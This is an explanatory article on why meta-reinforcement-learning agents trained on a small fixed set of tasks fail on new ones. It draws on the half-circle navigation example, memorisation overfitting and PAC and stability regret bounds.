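# Generalisation of meta-reinforcement-learning agents trained on a small fixed set of tasks

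## Meta-reinforcement learning and the fixed set of training tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can later learn a new one from a few attempts. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout, and learning each one from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous, so the developers train the robot in many kitchens beforehand. If they have only twenty kitchens to train it in, the robot may become very quick at finding the pans in any of those twenty but still struggle to find them in a new kitchen. Meta-RL agents trained on few tasks often fail in this way, and the failure usually shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

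### Tasks and the two loops

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns one environment by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects. Learning a good policy this way is slow. Beck and colleagues note that a standard algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions even on a toy navigation problem.

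In meta-RL, each task is one MDP. The tasks normally share their states and actions and differ in their rewards, their dynamics (the transition function) or both. They are drawn from a task distribution $p(M)$, which Bayesian writers call the prior. The agent does not know which task it is in. It gets several episodes in the same task, together called a "trial", and has to learn from experience what earns reward in that task. Its improvement during the trial is called adaptation.

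Meta-reinforcement learning therefore involves two learning processes. The inner loop adapts the agent to the current task by turning its experience there into behaviour. The outer loop runs across many trials in many tasks and adjusts the inner loop's parameters so that it adapts better. When training ends, the outer loop stops, and only the inner loop runs on a new task. Beck and colleagues point out that learning to adapt quickly takes much more training data than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that a learning procedure fitted to one collection of tasks may be worse on others.

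### How four algorithms adapt

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent neural network as the inner loop. At every time step, the network receives the environment's current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its internal state carries over between time steps and between episodes within a trial, and resets when a new task begins. The network's weights stay fixed during a trial, so all adaptation happens in the internal state.

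The inner loop of MAML is ordinary gradient-based learning from a carefully chosen starting point. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), the agent collects some episodes with initial parameters $\theta$, estimates the gradient of the return, and takes a small step in that direction: $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $J$ is the return on the current task and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop tunes $\theta$ so that the return *after* the step is high. In the paper's first navigation experiment, the agent was trained to perform well after one such step, computed from 20 episodes. Because its parameters change only between episodes, this kind of agent cannot adapt partway through an episode.

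PEARL separates inferring the task from acting in it. A task encoder uses the agent's experience so far to estimate which task the agent faces. The estimate is a probability distribution over a short vector of numbers, called the task latent. At the start of each episode, the agent samples one latent from the distribution, acts for the whole episode as though that guess were right, and then updates the distribution with what it saw. This is posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL mainly to reduce the amount of training data needed.

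*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) also has a task encoder, but its policy receives the whole distribution over latents, including its width, at every time step, so the agent can act on its uncertainty instead of on a single guess. A second network, the decoder, is used only during training and predicts the rewards and next states of the entire trial from the latent. Because these predictions cover the future as well as the past, the encoder learns to draw conclusions about places the agent has not yet visited.

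### The best possible policy, and regret

An agent that does not know its task does best by basing its actions on its whole history. It can summarise that history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible task. The agent starts with the prior $p(M)$ and updates it by Bayes' rule, so after a history $h$ the probability of task $M$ is proportional to $P(h \mid M)\,p(M)$. The Bayes-optimal policy, $\pi^*$, is the history-dependent policy with the highest expected return over the task distribution.

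Regret measures how far another policy $\pi$ falls short of it:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*, M}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, M}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the trial, so $T = kH$ for an agent that has $k$ episodes. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) uses the same quantity with costs instead of rewards, which reverses the subtraction. The outer average is over the true task distribution rather than the training tasks, so regret measures generalisation. Even the Bayes-optimal policy, which has zero regret, has to search for the goal, so a policy given the task from the start would usually do better.

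The Bayes-optimal agent tends to explore first and exploit afterwards because information is useful only while there is time to act on it. If the agent finds the goal in its first episode, it can collect the reward in all the later ones, but anything it learns on the last step of the trial is of no use. This ordering results from maximising return over the whole trial and requires no curiosity bonus. Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal and 15 steps per episode, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step and a reward of 1 for each step on the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode onwards does as well as an agent that knew the goal all along. A posterior-sampling agent guesses one cell per episode and walks straight to it, crossing cells it has already ruled out, and needs six episodes to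 reach the same performance.

### Fresh tasks or a fixed batch

All of this assumes that the outer loop can optimise over the task distribution itself, which depends on the supply of tasks. The original VariBAD algorithm and MAML's published procedure both draw new tasks from the distribution at each iteration, so the supply is effectively unlimited. When the distribution is continuous, almost every training task is new to the agent, so the training score is a fair estimate of performance on new tasks.

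In the other regime someone draws $N$ tasks once, before training begins, and the outer loop returns to those $N$ for as long as training lasts. These tasks are the training batch. The quantity that the outer loop maximises is now an average over the batch,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, M_i}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t,$$

and the policy that maximises it need not be the Bayes-optimal policy for $p(M)$. More training does not close the difference. Tamar and colleagues allow their learner unlimited interaction with all $N$ simulators, and the problem remains, because what is scarce is tasks and not experience of them.

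Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, observed that most meta-RL studies had assumed an endless supply of training tasks. Some early work nevertheless used a fixed set. Duan and colleagues sampled from 1,000 pre-generated layouts for their maze experiments, although they generated their simpler bandit problems at random. PEARL's training procedure takes a fixed batch of tasks as input, typically 100, with 30 more for testing. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in their formal account of the field, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice between drawing new tasks during training and re-sampling an initial set as a detail of the particular algorithm, but the choice matters a good deal for generalisation.

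Outside the laboratory, a fixed set of training tasks is often the only option. In lifelong learning, the training tasks are those the agent has met so far. Where each task needs its own simulator or has to be designed by hand, $N$ is limited by how many tasks people can build. The set is also fixed when training relies on logged data. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) starts from the complete training records of $N$ ordinary agents, each of which learned a different task, with no way to collect more. If each agent visited only the area around its own goal, it is impossible to tell from the records whether two of them came from two tasks with one goal each or from one task with two goals. This ambiguity can arise however large $N$ is, because it comes from where the agents went.

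### The half-circle task

A small navigation problem recurs in this literature because its optimal behaviour is easy to see. A point agent moves in the plane, and each action shifts its position by a chosen amount. A hidden goal lies on a semicircle of radius $R$ at $(R\cos\theta, R\sin\theta)$, with $\theta$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $\pi$. The agent earns a reward only when it is within a small distance $r$ of the goal. The angle alone specifies the task, so the task dimension is one.

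The best strategy is to go to the arc, sweep along it until the reward appears, and stay there. In the next episode, the agent heads straight for the remembered spot. Guessing is much worse because, with $R = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, a direct trip to one point on the arc tests only about an eighth of it.

The sweep is also unlike the solution to any single task. An ordinary agent that trains on one goal learns to walk directly to it. The logs of Dorfman and colleagues mostly contained such direct walks, yet their meta-RL agent learned to search along the arc. The task therefore distinguishes fairly cleanly between an agent that has learned to deal with an unknown goal and one that has only memorised routes to known goals. With a small batch, long stretches of the arc may hold no training goal. Task sampling is called sparse when there are so few training tasks that large parts of the distribution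 have none nearby. This is separate from the sparseness of the reward, which does not depend on the number of training goals. Rimon and colleagues ran the half-circle with batches of 10 to 40 goals.

### What a test score measures

"Performance on test tasks" can mean three different things, and papers do not always make clear which they report.

The weakest test uses new episodes of a training task. The agent isn't told which task it is in, so it still has to adapt, but it only has to identify which of the $N$ training tasks it faces. Some standard benchmarks allow only this test. In one, a simulated cheetah must run either forwards or backwards, so there are only two tasks and the agent trains on both. Zintgraf and colleagues' five-by-five grid is similar, because the goals drawn at random during training soon cover every cell where the goal could be. Good scores on these benchmarks are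 evidence that the agent explores well, but they don't measure how it performs on tasks it has never seen.

A held-out task is one that is not in the training batch. If it comes from the same distribution as the batch, the test is in-distribution. Regret applies to this case. The generalisation gap is the average return on training tasks minus the average return on held-out tasks. Interpreting the gap requires the returns as well, because an agent that fails on every task has a gap of zero but a large regret.

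Out-of-distribution tests use tasks from a different distribution than the training tasks. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the error on these tests separately from the in-distribution error. Duan and colleagues ran both kinds of test in their maze experiments. On 1,000 new mazes of the training size, the agent's second route to the target was no longer than its first in 91.7% of cases, compared with 71.4% on larger mazes, which it had never trained on. The agent still reached the target in about 97% of the larger mazes at the first attempt, so the increase in size mostly impaired its use of what it had just learned.

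It is not always clear whether an agent fails on new tasks because it trained on too few tasks or because the new ones are a different sort of problem. Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm, with 45 commonly used for training and five held out. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent that is nearly perfect on hidden variations of a single skill, matches a strong meta-RL baseline on the 45 training tasks, and fails on the other five. Because people designed the 50 tasks one by one rather than sampling them from a stated distribution, the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

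## Why a small training set makes an agent fail on new tasks

An agent that maximises its average return over a fixed batch of $N$ training tasks is optimised as if those were the only tasks it could face. The best policy under that assumption can perform badly on new tasks.

### A prior made of N points

Tamar and colleagues write the average return over the batch as an expected return under the empirical distribution $\hat{P}_N$, which gives probability $1/N$ to each task in the batch and zero to every other task. The policy that maximises this average is therefore Bayes-optimal for the prior $\hat{P}_N$ rather than $p(M)$.

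Under this prior, Bayes' rule gives training task $M_i$ the following probability after a history $h$:

$$\hat{P}_N(M_i \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid M_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(h \mid M_j)}$$

Here $P(h \mid M_i)$ is the probability that task $M_i$ would produce the observed states and rewards, given the agent's actions. The factors of $1/N$ cancel. A task outside the batch has prior probability zero, so its posterior probability is also zero, however well it fits the history. More experience does not change this, because Bayes' rule only rescales the prior probabilities.

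With this prior, the agent only has to identify which of $N$ known tasks it faces. The best strategy is to rule out candidates until one is left, or until all the remaining ones call for the same actions, and then carry out that solution. On the half-circle, this means picking an angle from a list of $N$ instead of estimating one that could take any value, as an agent with the true prior must.

An agent's behaviour on a new task depends on how noisy the tasks are. If every training task could have produced the agent's history by chance, its belief settles on the one that fits that history best, and it can become nearly certain of a wrong answer. Tamar and colleagues construct such a problem. Each task has its own binary number, the agent's path reveals the digits one by one with occasional errors, and only the last action affects performance. If the new task's number is missing from the training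 set, an agent following the policy that is best on that set cannot identify the most probable task and has a real chance of choosing the wrong final action.

Without noise, a new task can produce a history that is impossible in all $N$ training tasks. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so the belief is undefined. Such histories never occur in training, so the objective does not constrain what the policy does after them. Its behaviour then depends on how the network generalises from the histories it was trained on.

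This argument identifies only the policies that are best on the batch, and a trained network may not learn one of them (although in supervised prediction some trained networks do come close to the $N$-point Bayesian predictor). Several very different policies can also be equally good on the batch. On the half-circle, an agent could follow the rule "stay where the reward appeared", or it could work out which of the $N$ training goals it faces and go and stand on it. Knowing the exact goal saves at most a step or two in the second episode, so the two rules earn almost the same return in training. An agent trained on a small batch can therefore learn either rule, but only the first also works for new goals.

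### What ten goals cover on the half-circle

Dorfman and colleagues use the radii given earlier, 1 for the half-circle and 0.2 for the goal. Their agent can move at most 0.1 along each axis per step, and each episode ends after 60 steps.

When an agent trained on ten goals reasons exactly from the $N$-point prior, each stop without a reward rules out the training goals within 0.2 of that stop, and the remaining goals are equally likely. After the agent has ruled out six, each of the other four has probability 1/4. After it has ruled out nine, it is certain of the tenth before it has seen any reward. If the true goal is new and more than 0.2 from all ten, the agent checks every training goal without finding a reward.

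Simple geometry shows how often this would happen if the agent tested only the training goals. A stop at a training goal detects any new goal up to 0.2 away on either side, which is about 0.4 of an arc of length $\pi$. One random training goal therefore misses a given new goal with probability $1 - 0.4/\pi \approx 0.873$, and all $N$ of them miss it with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{0.4}{\pi}\right)^{N}.$$

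This slightly understates the problem, because new goals near the ends of the arc can have neighbours on one side only.

The result is quite different for an agent that walks from each training goal to the next along the arc and notices any reward it crosses. A straight line between two points on the arc passes within 0.2 of every point on the arc between them if the two are less than about 74 degrees apart. Fewer than one in twenty random batches of ten goals has a wider gap between neighbours. Most of the goals this agent misses lie beyond the outermost training goals. The agent also has enough time, because walking from the centre to one end of the arc and sweeping to the other takes fewer than 40 steps.

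| Training goals | New goals missed if the agent tests only training goals (formula) | The same, corrected for the ends of the arc | New goals missed if the agent sweeps between training goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 27% | about 10% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

These percentages are averages over random batches, calculated from geometry rather than measured on trained agents. The last column assumes that the agent walks all the way to each training goal. An agent that only just touched the edge of each rewarded circle would save a few steps in training and cross fewer new goals.

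Even so, with 20 training goals a sweeping agent would find the reward in about 98% of new tasks, so a bad score would have to come from what it did next. If the new goal is 0.3 away from the nearest training goal, the reward appears in a place where no training task offered one. The agent's network has only had to distinguish the training goals, so it may treat the reward as a sign of the nearest training goal. If the agent then goes to stand on that goal, it leaves the rewarded circle.

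### Search, inference and action

An agent with a task encoder, such as VariBAD, can therefore fail on a new task in three ways. Its search may skip the region where the goal lies, so it never receives a reward. It may find the reward but encode that experience as the latent of the wrong task. Or the encoder may produce a good latent for the new goal, but the policy may still act badly because in training it only received latents from the $N$ training tasks. All three failures lower the average return, which Rimon and colleagues compared on the half-circle, so the return alone doesn't show which occurred.

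The search is the easiest to check. The experimenter records the agent's path and counts the held-out tasks in which it enters the rewarded circle at least once. The experimenter can also start the agent inside the circle so that it doesn't need to search. Any remaining failure must then come from the encoder or the policy.

To check the encoder, an experimenter needs to know which task a latent represents. Rimon and colleagues fed the latents of synthetic tasks, each with a grid of positions, into VariBAD's reward decoder and drew the predicted rewards as a heat map. An experimenter could draw the same map for a held-out goal just after the agent has found it. If the predicted reward is highest at the nearest training goal, the agent has probably mistaken the new task for an old one. A wrong map is not conclusive, because the decoder was also trained on only $N$ tasks and may itself decode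 an unfamiliar latent incorrectly.

An experimenter can test the policy by bypassing the encoder. The experimenter searches for a latent whose heat map peaks at the held-out goal, gives it to the policy from the first step and watches where the agent goes. If the agent walks to the goal, the policy can handle the new latent and the fault lies earlier. If the agent wanders off or goes to a training goal, the policy is at fault. Repeating the test with training goals would show whether the test works.

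These tests suit some algorithms better than others. In RL², one recurrent network both infers the task and chooses the actions, so there is no separate latent to inspect or replace. MAML adapts by changing its weights, so the natural test is to compare the return before and after the change.

### Memorisation and learner overfitting

Research on supervised meta-learning, where the tasks are prediction problems, divides the failure differently. In that setting, each task comes with a few labelled examples $\mathcal{D}$, and the model has to predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$ from the same task. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, noticed that a model can sometimes do well on all its training tasks without using the examples at all. They call this complete memorisation and define it as

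$$I(\hat{y}^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0,$$

where $\hat{y}^*$ is the model's prediction, $\theta$ stands for the parameters it learned in training, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that once the input and the parameters are fixed, the task's own examples make no difference to the prediction. Such a model can still do well on new inputs from the training tasks. It fails on new tasks whenever the examples contain something it needs.

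Yin and colleagues showed what causes this in an experiment where a model had to learn a sine wave from a few points. Each task's wave had one of 20 amplitudes. MAML and a second algorithm, which summarises the examples with a neural network, both solved this easily and also handled new amplitudes. When the input also included a label identifying the amplitude, both algorithms ignored the example points, relied on the label and did poorly on new waves.

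In a more realistic experiment, the model had to judge how far an object in an image was rotated from its standard position. It was trained on 50 objects and tested on 15 others. A network can memorise the standard positions of 50 objects and recognise each object from its image, but it has to work out a new object's standard position from the examples. Some training runs produced models that memorised the positions, and others produced models that used the examples. The memorising models had lower training error, so choosing the model with the best training score would have favoured memorisation.

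A model can memorise its training tasks only if one fixed model can solve all of them. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) describes two tasks for which this is impossible. One requires the answer 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and the other requires the reverse. The model cannot tell from the image alone which answer is correct, so it has to look at the task's examples. Tasks like these are called mutually exclusive.

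Rajendran and colleagues describe a second kind of failure, which they call learner overfitting. The model does use each task's examples, but in a way that works well on the training tasks and does not carry over to new ones. This can happen whether or not the tasks are mutually exclusive. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, trace both kinds of overfitting to the same source as the $N$-point argument. They argue that the training loss is an average over a finite set of tasks, and a powerful enough model can fit them all.

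Agents in these settings may memorise their training tasks, but they don't always. Yin and colleagues tested MAML on a dataset of handwritten characters, giving each character the same label in every task. With 20 characters per task and one example of each, MAML classified only 7.8% of test cases correctly, compared with 5% for guessing. Rajendran and colleagues used the same dataset with fixed groups of five characters, stopped training early, and got 98% accuracy on new characters. They attribute this result to having enough training data, but the two set-ups differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference was responsible.

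In reinforcement learning, the agent's experience in the current task takes the place of the labelled examples, and its current observation takes the place of the new input. Memorisation overfitting means that the agent solves the training tasks without using its experience of them, which is possible only if it can identify the task from its observation. The robot cook from the survey by Beck and colleagues might recognise each of its twenty training kitchens on sight and know where the pans are. On the half-circle, the agent observes only its own position, which gives no information about the goal, so no fixed route to a single spot can succeed on all the goals. An agent that does well on a spread of training goals must therefore be using the rewards it has received. If it then fails on new goals, the cause is learner overfitting.

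In supervised meta-learning the model is given its examples, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to collect them. An agent that skips part of the arc when it searches fails to collect the right experience, and the supervised definitions have no counterpart to this failure. "Learner overfitting" therefore covers all three faults that can affect the half-circle agent.

Comparing performance before and after adaptation helps to distinguish the two kinds of overfitting. Yin and colleagues measured MAML's accuracy on training tasks before it had seen any examples. High accuracy at that point, together with poor results on new tasks, is a sign of memorisation. Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison for reinforcement-learning agents by subtracting the return before MAML's gradient step from the return after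 it. A negative result, known as negative adaptation, means that the step lowered the return. They trained a simulated humanoid to run in a given direction. It continued to run well in directions where it already did so before the step, but the step often made it worse in directions where it ran badly. If adaptation helped on training tasks but lowered the return on held-out ones, that would be evidence of learner overfitting.

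Mehta and colleagues interpret their result as overfitting to the training tasks, but it is weak evidence about small training sets. They drew directions at random from a continuous range throughout training and varied the width of the range, not the number of tasks. Their results were also unstable. In a simple navigation problem, changing the range of goals reduced successful training runs from five out of five to between one and three.

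### The uncertainty that training leaves behind

An agent trained on few tasks can fail on new ones even when it can see everything it needs. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance, which always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos correctly, so the best policy there is to trust the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better, even though it was never the best choice in training.

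Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with images of clothing. The agent sees an image and guesses what it shows. If the guess is correct, the episode ends. Otherwise, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again on the same image. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to give one fixed answer to each image. When that answer was wrong on a new image, the agent repeated it at every step. They compared DQN with a version that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that worked down its list of most likely labels. All three did equally well on the training images, but DQN did worst on new ones.

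Suppose that, based on the training evidence, a new image has a 90% chance of being a shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat. An agent that always answers "shirt" never gets the right answer in one case out of ten, so it loses 5 points on average in an episode of up to 50 steps. An agent that tries "coat" after a mistake loses only 0.1 points on average. Ghosh and colleagues also work out the best policy for an agent with no memory, which is to choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. In this example, the agent would answer "shirt" three times out of four and lose about 0.6 points on average in a long episode.

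In their general argument, Ghosh and colleagues treat the training data $\mathcal{D}$ as evidence about the environment. A limited set of training situations is consistent with many possible environments, and Bayes' rule gives each one a probability $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$. To the agent, a test episode is like being placed in an environment drawn at random from this distribution without being told which one. The agent therefore faces a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because the agent's lack of knowledge, rather than a limit of its sensors, hides the state. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in the epistemic POMDP.

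The best policy at test time therefore usually has to react to events during the episode, even if a fixed rule would be enough for an agent that knew the environment. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for one of the possible environments can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy at test time. The best policy may even take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments, just as looking through the windows is never the best choice for a robot that can read the map. Making the agent act more randomly does not reliably solve the problem, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation.

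The researchers' method, LEEP, trains several policies on overlapping random subsets of the training situations and penalises them for disagreeing with the combined policy. With 200 training levels per game, it scored higher than a standard algorithm on new levels of three video games and about the same on a fourth. This supports the argument, though not conclusively, because LEEP uses only four policies to represent everything the agent does not know. Some of the improvement also remained in a follow-up test when the researchers removed the penalty and only mixed the policies.

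A meta-RL agent has a memory but may not use it well. If it learned to recognise every training image, it would never guess wrong in training and so would never practise recovering from a wrong guess. On the half-circle, the agent does practise reacting to missing rewards, but only to work out which of the $N$ training goals it faces. Ghosh and colleagues did not study fixed batches of hidden tasks, but their reasoning extends to them if the task distribution is treated as unknown. Ten goals scattered along an arc are consistent with both a distribution that contains only those ten and one that covers the whole arc. An agent that optimises against $\hat{P}_N$ behaves as though the first were certain. An agent that allowed for both would keep sweeping past the last training goal and would stay in an unfamiliar place if it found a reward there.

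## How many tasks are enough: bounds for policies fitted to the training set

For goals on a half-circle, simple geometry shows how much of the arc a batch of 10 or 40 covers. For meta-RL more broadly, learning theory provides upper bounds on an agent's regret after training on $N$ tasks, and these hold for many task distributions at once. The most general bounds are informative only when $N$ is far larger than 40.

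### A guarantee about a sample of tasks

Most of these results are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees. For a policy $\hat\pi$ learned from $N$ tasks, they have the form

$$\Pr\left[\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

"Approximately" refers to the error $\varepsilon$, and "probably" to $\delta$, the chance that the guarantee fails. The sample consists of whole tasks rather than the labelled examples of supervised learning, so the probability is over which $N$ tasks are drawn for training. Ten half-circle goals might by bad luck all lie near one end of the arc, and $\delta$ allows for such batches. Running more episodes in the same ten tasks does not increase $N$.

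Regret is an average over new tasks, so a low value doesn't guarantee good performance on each of them. An agent whose average regret is 5% of the maximum might be slightly below the optimum on every task, or it might be optimal on nineteen tasks out of twenty and fail completely on the other.

### The best policy on the batch

Tamar and colleagues study the policy with the lowest average cost on the $N$ training tasks, which is also the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior over those tasks. They assume finitely many states, actions and costs, so the number of deterministic history-dependent policies is also finite. A standard argument then gives an upper bound on regret.

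Suppose that someone fixes one policy before drawing the tasks. Its total cost over $T$ steps lies between 0 and $C_{\max}T$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a single step. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average cost on $N$ random tasks is within $C_{\max}T\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ of its expected cost, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A learner, however, chooses its policy after seeing the tasks, and out of a great many policies some will look good by luck. The estimate therefore has to hold for all the policies at once, which means dividing $\delta$ by their number, $|\bar{\mathcal{H}}|$. The chosen policy may still look better than it is by the resulting margin, and the Bayes-optimal policy may look worse by the same margin, so the regret is at most twice the margin:

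$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\bar{\mathcal{H}}|/\delta)\,C_{\max}^2T^2}{N}}.$$

The bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, but even the logarithm grows exponentially with the horizon $T$. Each step adds a state, an action and a cost to the history, so there are about $(|S||A||C|)^T$ possible histories, where $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|C|$ are the numbers of states, actions and costs. A policy chooses an action for every history, so there are about $|A|^{(|S||A||C|)^T}$ policies.

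In a problem with two states, two actions and two possible costs, there are about 512 histories after three steps. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that regret is at most a tenth of the maximum requires about 72,000 training tasks for three steps and about 150 billion for ten.

The bound doesn't cover continuous problems such as the half-circle, where the number of policies is infinite. Tamar and colleagues give an example of how badly a policy can generalise when the set of policies isn't finite. Each task has two actions with fixed rewards, both random numbers between 0 and 1. A sensible agent tries both actions and then repeats the better one. Another policy could try both, then repeat the better one if the pair of rewards matches a training task and the worse one if it doesn't. The two policies have the same return on the training tasks, but on new tasks the second almost always repeats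 the worse action.

### Tasks as binary strings

Tamar and colleagues show that the exponential dependence on $T$ is unavoidable, at least in the worst case. In their problem with binary numbers, even $2^T$ training tasks leave substantial regret.

Each task there is a string of $T$ binary digits. At step $t$, the agent moves to a state labelled 0 or 1, and the label nearly always matches the $t$-th digit. At the end, the agent chooses between two actions, one with a loss of 0 and the other with a loss of 1. A fixed table lists which is which for every string. The table can be arbitrary, so knowing the right action for 100 gives no information about the right action for 101.

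With $T=3$ there are eight tasks. An agent with the true prior has in effect seen the whole table, so it reads the string, takes the right action and loses almost nothing. Suppose instead that the training batch is eight random draws. Each draw misses a given string with probability 7/8, so all eight miss it with probability $(7/8)^8 \approx 0.344$. On average, about $8 \times 0.344 \approx 2.7$ of the eight tasks never appear in training.

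Suppose 101 is one of them and the agent is tested on it. Because the $N$-point prior gives this string zero probability, the agent treats one digit as an error and chooses the correct action for a similar training task, such as 100 or 111. This is no better than guessing. If the table had been filled in by coin tosses, the agent would choose wrongly in half of the unseen tasks, for an average loss of about 0.17.

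Longer strings do not help, even though the batch doubles in size with every extra digit. The unseen share approaches $1/e$, or about 37%. With a fixed batch of 20 tasks, it approaches 100%:

| Digits ($T$) | Possible tasks ($2^T$) | Expected share unseen after $2^T$ draws | Expected share unseen after 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 34% | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 36% | 53% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 37% | 98% |

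The upper and lower bounds are both exponential but very far apart. For three-digit strings, 40 random draws include all eight tasks with more than 95% probability, and the regret is then close to zero. The upper bound requires about 27 million draws to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 with the same confidence.

The construction also depends on features that many meta-RL problems lack. Its table is arbitrary, while nearby goals on the half-circle call for nearly the same movements. Its number of tasks doubles with every step, but a single angle specifies a half-circle task however long the episode lasts, which is why bounds based on estimating the task distribution can do better. Finally, the agent makes one decision and cannot correct it. Tamar and colleagues point out that over $k$ episodes an agent could choose at random in the first, observe the cost, and choose correctly in the other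 $k-1$. Even the $N$-point policy would usually recover this way, because the first cost shows which action is right and rules out every training task that requires the other.

### Regularisation and stability

Tamar and colleagues get a different upper bound by adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\rVert_2$ to the training objective at every step. Here $\lambda$ is a positive weight and $\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)$ is the list of probabilities the policy gives to the actions after history $h_t$. The norm is 1 if the policy gives all the probability to one action and smallest if all actions are equally likely. The agent therefore commits to an action only if this lowers its training cost by more than it raises the penalty.

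The penalty is meant to make learning stable. A method has uniform stability $\beta$ if removing any one training task changes the learned policy's score on any task by at most $\beta$. If $\beta$ is small, the policy's score on a training task depends little on having trained on that task, so it is a fair estimate of the score on a new one. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) proved that stability gives a PAC guarantee, which improves with $N$ as long as $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$.

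A penalty produces stability by limiting how much the trained policy can change when one task is removed. Let $d$ be the distance between the policy trained on all $N$ tasks and the policy trained on all but one. The penalty makes the training objective curve upwards around its minimum, so the second policy scores worse on the full batch by at least about $\lambda d^2$. The two objectives differ in only one task out of $N$, so this difference in score is at most about $cd/N$, for some constant $c$. Together, these bounds give $d \le c/(\lambda N)$, so the two policies must be closer when there are more tasks or the penalty is heavier.

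Earlier proofs of this kind relied on the objective being convex, and the expected cost in an MDP is not a convex function of the policy. The main technical result of Tamar and colleagues is that the penalised objective has the necessary curvature anyway. They obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2\lambda T + 3s\,C_{\max}T + \frac{2\kappa}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{N} + 2s\right),$$

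where $s = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$ and $\kappa = 2D^2C_{\max}^2T^2|A|$.

For a fixed $\lambda$, every term after the first shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the bound never falls below the first term, $2\lambda T$, which accounts for optimising a distorted objective. Reducing $\lambda$ lowers this floor but makes learning less stable. The best compromise is to make $\lambda$ proportional to $N^{-1/4}$. The bound then also falls as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many tasks.

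The constant $D$ limits how much more likely a history can be in one task than in another when the agent follows the same policy in both. Tamar and colleagues estimate it from a simpler quantity,

$$q = \sup \frac{P_M(s',c\mid s,a)}{P_{M'}(s',c\mid s,a)},$$

the largest ratio between the probabilities that two tasks $M$ and $M'$ give to the same next state $s'$ and cost $c$, after the same state $s$ and action $a$. Over $T$ steps these ratios can multiply, so $D$ can be as large as $q^T$. Since the bound contains $D^2$, the exponential dependence on the horizon returns.

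Requiring $q$ to be finite severely restricts the tasks. If any event is possible in one task and impossible in another, $q$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. This happens on the half-circle, where a given spot always gives a reward in some tasks and never in others. Adding random noise to every transition makes $q$ finite, but usually still large. With seven states, two possible costs and a 10% chance that noise replaces the normal outcome, $q$ is about 127, and $q^{2T}$ is about 4 trillion after three steps.

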